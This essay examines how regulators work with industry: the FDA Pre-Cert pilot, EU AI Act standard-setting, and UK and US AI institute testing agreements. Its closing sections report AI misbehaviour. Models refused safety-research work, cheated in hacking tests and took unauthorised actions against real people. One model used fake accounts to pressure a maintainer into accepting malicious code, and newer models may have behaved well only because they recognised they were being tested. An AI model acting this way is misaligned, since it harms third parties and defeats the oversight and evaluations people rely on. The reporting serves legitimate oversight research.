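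*Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance*, a paper on governing AI and digital health, acknowledges that the nine companies included smaller firms and non-profits but finds the list weighted toward large corporations. It argues that such programmes should favour small and medium-sized companies, which produce many of the innovations. Another reason to favour smaller companies is that those with large quality departments can produce measures easily, and a scheme designed around what they already record might suit them best. The FDA in effect replied that it had picked a broad range of developers, taken comments from everyone and opened the 2019 tests to volunteers.

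The FDA had a harder time defending the measures themselves. It wanted companies to be free to show excellence in their own way, which is reasonable when a two-person start-up and Samsung are applying for the same status. But before each appraisal, FDA staff and the company agreed which products and activities to examine and drew up a proposal for what to measure, so the company had a say in how the FDA would judge it. The FDA later conceded that it had carried out the first appraisals without preset criteria and that the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions.

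### What stopped it

The pilot ended in September 2022 with the FDA report *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), which concluded that the scheme was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities". Much of the trouble came from the De Novo process, in which the FDA creates a new device type and can attach special controls, which are requirements for every device of that type. If the FDA had written its appraisal of Fitbit, for example, into the controls for a heart-rhythm app, other companies with similar apps would have had to meet them too, whether or not they had joined the pilot. The FDA also had too little to test, because the pilot had only nine participants and few eligible products.

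An opinion piece in Medtech Insight's *Digital Health Precertification* argues that tying the pilot to De Novo in response to the senators weakened it from the start. This is probably right, but the senators had asked a fair question about the FDA's authority. If the agency had gone ahead without settling it, a competitor or patient group could have challenged the first product it approved.

A new statute would have solved the problem with special controls, but the FDA still wouldn't have known when it was safe to skip a review. It found that an appraisal could not replace a product's own clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk devices, and it could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

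The FDA learned a good deal about how modern software companies work, including how they automate tests and use live data to spot malfunctions. It collected 250 performance measures and sorted them into nine categories, such as complaints, defects and security. It found that tracking such measures over time was more informative than reading a company's written procedures. The companies volunteered much of this information, unlike the European carmakers, who mostly kept their emissions data to themselves. One likely reason is that the nine companies stood to gain a faster route to market, whereas the carmakers faced a stricter limit. Even so, the FDA struggled to combine what the companies sent into one consistent method.

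The outcome is hard to call regulatory capture, because the companies did not get their faster route and the FDA published findings that undercut its own proposal. The pilot also produced no evidence about safety, because the FDA never authorised a product under the new scheme.

### Agreeing the changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan solves a smaller problem by letting a company make planned changes to a device without another submission. The plan lists the changes and the tests that each must pass. The company submits it with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. The company can make the changes only if the FDA authorises the plan.

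The FDA set out the idea in an April 2019 discussion paper on machine-learning software. The paper borrowed Pre-Cert's aim of overseeing a product throughout its life, and it also expected companies to show good development practices. But each plan covered a single device. In February 2020 the FDA authorised such a plan for Caption Health's software, which guides medical staff as they take ultrasound images of the heart.

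Congress put these plans into law in December 2022, three months after the Pre-Cert report, as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers all devices, not just software. A company can make the changes in its plan as long as the device remains safe and effective. If a competitor later claims that its own product is equivalent to the device, the FDA compares that product with the version it reviewed before any changes under the plan.

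The FDA finalised its guidance for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under the guidance, a plan should contain a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA had published guiding principles for such plans in 2023 with the Canadian and British regulators, its partners on the machine-learning practice principles.

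Consider software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head and moves urgent cases up the radiologist's queue. The FDA clears a version that finds 90% of bleeds. The authorised plan lets the company retrain the model on more scans and extend it to a second brand of scanner. For either change, the company must test the new model on scans it has never used in training, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate must be above 88%. The rate of false alarms must not rise. A year later, the company has a new model:

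1. **Retraining.** On scanners already covered, the model finds 470 of 500 bleeds, or 94%. The lower end of the interval is about 92%. False alarms have not increased, so the company can release the update for these scanners.
2. **New scanner.** The company has only 100 scans with bleeding from the second brand, and the model finds 91. That rate is better than the original 90%, but with so few scans the lower end is about 84%. The company has to collect more scans before it can make this change.
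3. **Release.** The company records the results, updates the instructions for users and watches for problems. It does not send the FDA a new 510(k).
4. **Something outside the plan.** The company's engineers find that the model can also detect strokes caused by blocked arteries. This is a new medical use, so the company has to go back to the FDA.

In this example, the FDA and the company agree on a number before anyone knows the result, and the FDA never has to decide whether the company has an excellent culture. The first Pre-Cert appraisals had no number agreed in advance. This approach also saves less work, because the first version still goes through a full review and the company has to predict what it will want to change. A company can realistically do that when it plans to retrain a model on more scans. It would be much harder for a product built on another company's general-purpose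 model, which the supplier might replace at any time.

By 2025 the FDA was authorising these plans as part of ordinary 510(k) clearances, including for radiology software. The public summary of a clearance can show that a device has a plan, but not how often the company has used it or whether the updates helped patients. Most of that evidence stays in the company's quality records, which are available to FDA inspectors on request but generally not to outside researchers.

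## The EU AI Act: officials and companies drafting standards and a code of practice

The FDA could drop precertification because no law depended on it. The EU had less flexibility with AI because its AI Act became law in 2024, with fixed dates for companies to comply, before anyone had written the technical standards for doing so.

The EU chose two drafting methods. A committee with many company experts writes harmonised standards for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Independent chairs wrote a code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and met separately with the companies that build these models.

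### Standards that missed two deadlines

The Act requires high-risk systems to have representative data, human oversight and an "acceptable" level of remaining risk, among other things. It does not specify how representative the data must be or how much risk is acceptable. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten such topics, and they assigned the work to their joint committee, JTC 21. Companies that follow the standards will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Most providers may assess their own high-risk systems, so the standards will often determine what a company checks.

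The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records how far the dates slipped.

| | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Standards ready | April 2025 | Committee missed this and a second deadline in August 2025 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 |

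Legislators postponed the duties in May 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and gave the missing standards as one reason. A committee with no power to make law had therefore helped to decide when a law would apply. (EASA's aviation proposal, which responds to the same Act, also relied on an unfinished committee standard.)

By late 2026 the Commission had accepted one standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management. It announced on 19 October that it had published the reference to the standard, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. JTC 21 was still working on the rest, so a company could get the presumption of conformity for its quality procedures but not for its data or human oversight. That month the Commission also proposed reforms to speed up standardisation and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness'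 *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

### What Commission officials did in the committee

Formally, the Commission cannot interfere with a standard's content after the standards bodies accept its request and before they deliver the text. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, *Journal of Standardisation*, June 2026) argues that in AI the Commission interfered "in exceptional ways" and took an active part in working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights.

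This is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Hennessy and Mügge examined more than fifty documents and interviewed ten people off the record. Their claim that officials weighed in on working groups' texts relies on two interviewees from JTC 21 and a campaign group's report, and they cautiously mark the matching entry in their table "not observed". They also describe the interference as something the Commission has admitted. The statement they quote says the Commission was involved "much more than usual", but describes officials as following and monitoring the work.

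In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said it had registered seven officials with JTC 21 as non-voting observers. Five came from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. Officials attended plenary, working-group and task-group meetings, advised on the law and reviewed drafts, but the Commission said they did not take part in drafting.

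The distinction between reviewing and drafting matters little here. If an official tells a committee that the Commission will reject a clause, the committee has a strong reason to change it, whoever writes the replacement. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft harmonised standard for the Act against the checklist used for final approval. They found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. The experts in JTC 21 therefore knew what the Commission would want many months before it had to decide.

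The Commission will also make the final assessment itself. It has often left that job to outside consultants, including Ernst & Young, which works for technology companies and has people on JTC 21. Doing the work in-house avoids that conflict but creates another, because the unit that advises the drafters is also one of the units with the expertise to judge the result. Applying the FDA's rule on deciding officials would at least stop the same person from advising the drafters and judging their work.

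### Risk to whom?

The best-documented dispute was about the word "risk". Many companies wanted Europe to use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (January 2025) reports that a Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the corresponding European text.

In ISO/IEC 42001, risk means risk to the organisation. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and tests suggest that it marks down women who have taken maternity leave. The company could compare the cost of fixing this with the sales it might lose and the lawsuits it might face, and might decide not to fix it. Under the AI Act, the relevant risk is to the applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights.

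The international standard covers an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act covers products, so a company with excellent procedures could still sell a biased product.

Members of JTC 21, as well as officials, challenged the ISO definition. The European Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for the Act's requirement on quality management. The committee agreed to go through the international text line by line, keep what fitted and depart from it where necessary. One expert who sat on both the European and international committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the US and large technology companies had made "a big push" to adopt the international text unchanged.

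This argument delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected companies of stalling to keep the work at ISO, but Corporate Europe Observatory offers no direct evidence for that, and a disagreement this basic would slow down any committee. The quality management standard was still the first to be finished. The episode is a fairly good reason to include officials in drafting, since a text with the wrong idea of risk would otherwise have reached the Commission much later.

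The experts were less happy when, in October 2025, CEN and CENELEC suspended their normal consensus process for six badly delayed drafts and planned to have a small group finish them before the regular working groups saw them. The Commission says it had urged the two bodies to deal with the delays. Hennessy and Mügge call the step unprecedented but do not establish whether the Commission pressed for this particular remedy. Several national standards bodies, including the American one, raised concerns. A small group can write faster, but it takes over much of the stage at which outsiders say they have the most influence.

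### Counting the experts

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory tried to build one by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then adding names from other people's posts, conference profiles and similar sources. It found 143 people.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
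| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, but most of those firms had only one.

It is hard to know how well these figures describe the whole committee. The Commission put the membership at more than 200 at the time, while Hennessy and Mügge cite a figure of over 1,000. Consultants and corporate standards staff have more reason to mention the committee online than civil servants or trade unionists do, because advertising their role can bring them business or status. This is an obvious reason to expect a bias in who mentions it, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw none. The Observatory is also a campaign group and later took its complaint to the Ombudsman, but it explained its method, and several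 insiders thought the list looked accurate.

The standards bodies have not responded directly to the count. JTC 21's secretariat did not respond to a request for a membership list. Given a chance to reply in the Ombudsman's inquiry, CEN and CENELEC described a committee website, a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and their public consultations on finished drafts.

The European Commission gave a different figure. In a survey that JTC 21 began in March 2025, civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that outsiders cannot access, and the Commission gave no response rate. "Independents" could also include some people the campaigners counted as consultants. A year earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

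### Why civil society finds it hard to take part

Having offices in several countries may help a company more than having many people on the committee, because national standards bodies cast the votes in JTC 21 and the company can join several of them. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national body had agreed, but they had been well placed to shape it. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries expressed very similar views, and all turned out to have the same line manager.

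EU law gives four organisations the right to take part in standards work, without a vote, on behalf of consumers, workers, environmental interests and small firms. The EU gives the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC an average of €366,000, but this has to cover all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. Experts usually pay for their own travel. One person from a non-profit waited nine months to get access to documents, and had to argue with people who had worked on standards for twenty years.

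Much of the relevant text also comes from ISO and IEC, where these organisations have no automatic right to join a committee. Some committees have turned down ETUC and the groups that represent small firms and the environment. By the time an international text reaches JTC 21, the committee that wrote it has settled many questions without them.

Even so, outsiders have real roles in the work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk and quality management. ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. An official said that in one national committee, about twenty people keep up with the work and at most five write the standards. A few persistent people can therefore influence the standards if somebody pays for their time.

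Members of JTC 21 may not reveal the names or employers of others at a meeting, which makes outside scrutiny harder. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the committee to follow rules like those for the European Commission's expert groups, which would make members' affiliations and meeting minutes public. The Commission answered that the conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI companies, whose expertise the committee needs. That is a good reason not to copy those rules, but the committee could still publish members' employers without excluding anyone.

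The Commission also argued that drafts and minutes are not yet part of EU law, so the public's right to see finished harmonised standards does not extend to them. The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that the Court of Justice has not ruled on access to minutes and lists of participants. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. The Ombudsman was satisfied that the Commission reviews standards properly before approving them, but encouraged it to push the standards bodies to be more open.

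### A code written by independent chairs

A different group drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models. The AI Office appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions before drafting began. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They published the final code on 10 July 2025, about two months late but three weeks before the Act's duties for model companies began to apply.

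Because the drafts are public, it is possible to follow a provision from one to the next. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that makers of the most advanced models would have to assess. By the third draft it was on a list of additional risks for companies to consider. The final code names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess:

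- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Companies still have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more say over whether discrimination counts as one.

The change could be defended on legal grounds, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker software can discriminate against job applicants. But the same definition refers to harm to fundamental rights, so the code moved away from something legislators had asked for. Calling this capture, in Carpenter and Moss's sense, would also require showing that companies brought it about.

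More of the provision on outside testing remained in the final code. The first draft called for independent expert assessment in fairly general terms, and the third made this a commitment to get an external assessment before release, with exceptions. The final code still requires external evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. A company is also excused if it looks early for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days. This second exception could become a large loophole if qualified evaluators remain scarce.

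Corporate Europe Observatory thought the process was at least as friendly to industry as standard-setting, because model companies had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend. The Commission said that these companies were the main addressees of the code and that all participants would receive minutes of the workshops. The Act also distinguishes between model providers, whom the AI Office may invite to help draw up a code, and other groups, which may support the process. These reasons explain the companies' privileged access, but participants who only received the minutes still could not respond to the companies' arguments during the workshops.

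### Committee or chairs?

| | JTC 21 standards | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Experts from national standards bodies | Independent chairs |
| Time to first finished text | 41 months from the Commission's first request | Just over nine months from the opening meeting |
| Public access | Consultation on finished drafts | Three published drafts |
| Companies' main advantage | Places in several national delegations | Separate workshops with the chairs |
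| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity | A way to show compliance, without the presumption |

The code took much less time to write, but it was also an easier job. It applies to few companies, leaves more of the detail to them, and did not have to pass a ballot. JTC 21 has to cover systems as different as exam software and medical devices, with requirements precise enough for a company to test its product against.

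Industry text is easier to trace in the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found from JTC 21's progress chart that more than a third of the standards the committee was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC standards. Company representatives had edited six of seven ISO/IEC standards with a named editor. This is only a rough measure, because an editor does not decide the content alone and JTC 21 may still change the text, as it did with quality management.

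No comparable figure exists for the code, because companies mostly asked for changes to text that the chairs had written. Their influence may be clearer in the code's form, since it requires a safety and security framework, a type of document that several of the largest AI companies were already publishing voluntarily. Starting from existing practice made the code easier to sign, but probably also made it harder to ask for something that no company was doing.

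### Who signed, and what happens if they break it

By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Refusing to sign the code does not exempt a company from the law, so Meta must show by other means that it meets the same obligations. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that breaks the code is not automatically breaking the law, but it loses its simplest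 way of showing that it complies. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

The Commission has not asked any standards body to write harmonised standards for these models, according to the European Parliament, so the code may remain the main guide for some time. Parts of it are still open to interpretation. One commitment requires companies to divide up responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risk. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines what this commitment means and offers a checklist. It came out on 28 October, almost three months after enforcement began.

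## AI institutes: testing agreements with frontier developers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models only with the developers' agreement, and they cannot block a release. If AISI finds something alarming before a launch, it can warn the company and ministers, but the company decides whether to go ahead. The EU, by contrast, can now evaluate a general-purpose model and fine the company that built it.

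The institutes mainly design tests and run them with developers' help, whereas in most of the earlier cases officials and companies wrote a document together. A test method can still become the first draft of a standard, so it matters who designed it.

### Two institutes without a veto

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute. According to Jones (2026), *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, it is a directorate of a ministry, and its stated purpose is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that it will hear about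 incidents, or that anyone will act when it disagrees with a company about safety.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency within the US Commerce Department. It too began as an AI Safety Institute. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that by late 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

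CAISI has no veto either, but the US government can put pressure on a company in other ways. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration banned exports of an earlier generation of Anthropic's Mythos model after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass the model's guardrails. The administration later restored access. Jones does not connect the ban to CAISI's tests, but an American developer has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of.

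Taxpayers fund both institutes through their parent departments. AISI's Alignment Project funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended. In February 2026 it announced grants to 60 projects and total funding of £27 million from AISI and its partners.

AISI has recruited many of its staff from the field it studies. By February 2024 it had hired leaders from DeepMind and the University of Oxford and taken on 23 researchers in about four months. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing technical talent into government despite paying less than private companies.

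It is harder to trace where staff go afterwards, but people often change jobs within this small field. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of California's AI law with more than a dozen contributors, notes that one writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports under that law. None of these moves involves an institute's staff. Still, an evaluator who used to work at a frontier developer, or might want a job at one, is exposed to the cultural capture that Kwak described.

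### What the agreements cover

| Date | Agreement |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | UK and US institutes agree to test models jointly and share access, research and staff |
| August 2024 | US institute announces agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| December 2025 | AISI expands its work with Google DeepMind through a research memorandum |
| May 2026 | AISI announces a partnership with Microsoft |
| May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |

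The American agreements let the government evaluate models before release and study them afterwards, according to MeriTalk. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. CAISI expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so a company receives the findings and decides what to fix.

Evaluators can get much deeper access than customers do. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had the complete written reasoning of every model they analysed, and they ran the models without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The six researchers, all from AISI, describe confidentiality terms agreed with Anthropic, under which a small number of people at each organisation could read full transcripts and a larger group could read versions without the sensitive information.

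Much less is public about the general terms. The announcements do not specify how many days evaluators get before a launch, or whether a company can read a report in advance, ask for cuts or delay it. CAISI has renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but MeriTalk reports only that the changes reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

American policy on testing has been just as hard to examine. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The text was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

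Anthropic has been more open about the terms it gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an investigation of several hacking incidents. Anthropic agreed to provide transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let its employees share confidential information. The initial agreement lasted eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it. If a company can publish this much about one investigation, governments could probably publish similar terms from their own agreements without revealing trade secrets.

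### From a pre-release model to a published report

AISI's sabotage tests are a fairly well-documented example of how these agreements work. AI companies increasingly use their own models to help with safety research. A model that secretly sabotaged this work could make its successors more dangerous, and the damage might be hard to notice. AISI tested whether Anthropic's models would sabotage such research.

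1. **Access.** Anthropic gave AISI an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 before release. AISI also tested two models that were already available, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.
2. **Scenario.** AISI simulated a model working as a coding assistant inside an AI company. A typical request might be to write a program that detects dishonest answers from another model.
3. **Testing.** AISI built its test on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI model plays the user and makes up realistic responses to whatever the tested model does.
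4. **Analysis.** Evaluators looked for sabotage, such as deliberately broken code, and for other unwanted behaviour.
5. **Publication.** AISI published its first results on 26 November 2025, two days after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. The full report, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, followed in April and covered four models.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, but the early Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Such refusals are a problem for a company that wants to use its models for this work, though a much less serious one than sabotage would have been. AISI then expanded the tests and used them on early versions of two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

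Private access mattered mainly because it let AISI test Opus 4.5 before its public release, when Anthropic could still have changed it. Petri is open source, so an outside researcher could have run a similar test on Sonnet 4.5 as soon as it went on sale. AISI started from Petri, which Anthropic made, so Anthropic's view of what bad behaviour looks like may have influenced the scenarios AISI thought to try, even though anyone can inspect the tool.

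Both institutes have also tested how well companies protect their models against attackers. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits this work with "concrete security improvements" at the two companies. OpenAI says it fixed two weaknesses in its ChatGPT agent within one business day of CAISI reporting them. This is good evidence that testing under such agreements can make a product safer quickly.

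NIST referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details of the weaknesses and fixes rather than describing them itself. There may be sound security reasons for this, but it also lets each company choose how to word the description of its own flaws.

### From test methods to standards and state law

None of the institutes' methods has become an accepted route to approval, as DO-178 did, though some are spreading.

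AISI's clearest influence is through Inspect, a software framework for testing AI models, which it made public in April 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the US, and they hope it will become the industry standard. A shared framework makes results easier to compare and saves new testing firms money. It doesn't settle which dangers to test for, or how bad a result has to be before a company should delay a release.

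NIST has a more direct route because writing guidance is part of its job. It published drafts on managing the misuse of powerful models in July 2024 and January 2025, and one on automated benchmark tests in January 2026. In February 2026 CAISI started an initiative on standards for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such guidance is voluntary, but courts, buyers and other regulators can refer to it.

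Companies help develop some of the testing methods. In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to AI developers, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with CAISI. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risk from models used in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale knows the field well, but it also has customers whose models might score badly on such a test, so CAISI has good reason to check the questions and scoring itself.

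State law could eventually give these methods more force. California's SB 53 lets frontier developers design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it, and gives public bodies a way to check their claims. The largest developers must describe how they take account of national and international standards and best practices the industry agrees on. If NIST's testing guidance became one of those standards, a developer that ignored it would be expected to explain why. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which Ziosi attributes partly to California's example.

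| Route | What has happened | What supporters expect |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Other institutes and evaluators use it | It becomes the industry standard |
| NIST guidance | NIST has published drafts | Companies and buyers rely on it |
| AI agents | CAISI has started a standards initiative | Standards bodies adopt the results |
| State laws | Developers must explain their use of standards | Institute methods become the usual benchmark |

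California's law does not prescribe a particular test, and the state wrote it to collect more evidence about AI risks before making stricter rules. So the laws of California and New York do not yet make an institute's method binding. The nearest thing to joint drafting is a plan AISI published in October 2026, listing the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. AISI intends to develop these practices with industry and others. If that work produces a text, a public record of the early drafts would show how much the companies changed it.

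### Publishing bad news

AISI has published results unfavourable to AI developers. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. On 28 September it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. AISI named the product in its headline. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, by contrast, published its diesel measurements in 2011 without identifying the cars.

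Astra had been on sale for more than three weeks by then, so customers who had already started using it could not have considered the finding when they chose it. Still, publishing after a launch is often sensible, since the company may need time to fix a problem and evaluators need time to check their work.

Companies can also withhold a model entirely. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones. About a month earlier, AISI had disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked real people during a test. The timing looks bad, but other explanations are plausible. Anthropic said it had limited the model to some US organisations and was working with the US government to widen access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company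 had also paused some external hacking tests after the incident.

Later that month AISI lost access for a different reason. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The companies had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". The White House reversed its position in October (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is a long time when companies release major models only weeks apart. AISI's access therefore depends on the US government as well as the companies.

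Political pressure is a concern for CAISI too. In November, the Associated Press article carried by PBS News reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Capture theory is mainly about industry's influence rather than political pressure, but an administration that wants American AI companies to succeed could want the same lenient findings that the companies want.

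### Two reports on one incident

The best evidence about AISI's independence comes from a test that went wrong. In July 2026 AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately left the models connected to the internet and ran them without their usual cyber safeguards. In ten of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

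Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, contained the incident within about an hour and published an account of it a week later.

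AISI and Anthropic then each investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way and published separate reports on 23 October. They had shared and discussed their findings beforehand, so the reports are not fully independent of each other.

Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the moment just before the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the situation.

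After about four edits, Mythos 5 would usually say, when asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm someone, but it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would hurt real people. The result depends partly on the question, because only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

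The models' written reasoning helps to explain this, and AISI could not have studied it properly as an ordinary customer. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit thought about harming real people or systems. Mythos 5 often concluded on weak evidence that its target was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

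Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models behaved much better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models held back because they realised they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of this in the reasoning of Opus 5.5.

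The reason for the newer models' good results matters to anyone deciding whether to use them. If training made the models safer, they should also behave better in ordinary work, but if they mostly recognised the test, their results are weak evidence of what they would do when they thought nobody was watching. Both explanations could be partly true, and AISI did not claim to have settled the question.

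AISI published the less flattering explanation after long discussions with Anthropic and while still relying on it for access, which is fairly strong evidence of independence. But AISI also had its own reputation to protect, because its staff had left the internet connection on. XenoSpectrum adds that the instructions for some exercises mistakenly ruled out the network that models needed for the intended solution. A report on the model's failings could draw attention away from these errors. AISI did acknowledge that evaluation environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, and it no longer gives models internet access in these exercises.

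Anthropic also had mixed interests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, which is bad publicity for the company. But an explanation based on better training is more helpful to a company selling the newer models. AISI has arranged for METR to review the transcripts. That review should be more informative than another exchange between AISI and Anthropic, because METR neither built the model nor ran the test.

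### Does needing permission soften the findings?

Voluntary access can affect an institute's work even without a threat from the developer. Evaluators know they will need the company's cooperation to test its next model, so they might choose milder wording or hold back an inconvenient result because they aren't completely sure of it. Outsiders would see only the finished report. EASA was in a similar position with Daedalean, except that it could still refuse to approve the product.

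The published record doesn't show that the institutes have softened their findings to keep access to models. AISI's reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra are blunt, and both appeared while AISI still needed access. But outsiders can't tell from the record what the institutes left out, and CAISI's evaluations of unreleased models are particularly hard for them to check.

Researchers could test for softening by comparing AISI's reports on closed models with its reports on open-weight ones, which anyone can download and test without the developer's permission. Milder language for similar results on closed models would be a warning sign. Researchers would need to interpret the comparison carefully, because many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and a British institute might have political reasons to treat them more harshly. A simpler safeguard would be for each institute to publish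 a list of its evaluations, with the dates on which it received the model, reported to the company and published. The list could leave out confidential results and still show long delays.

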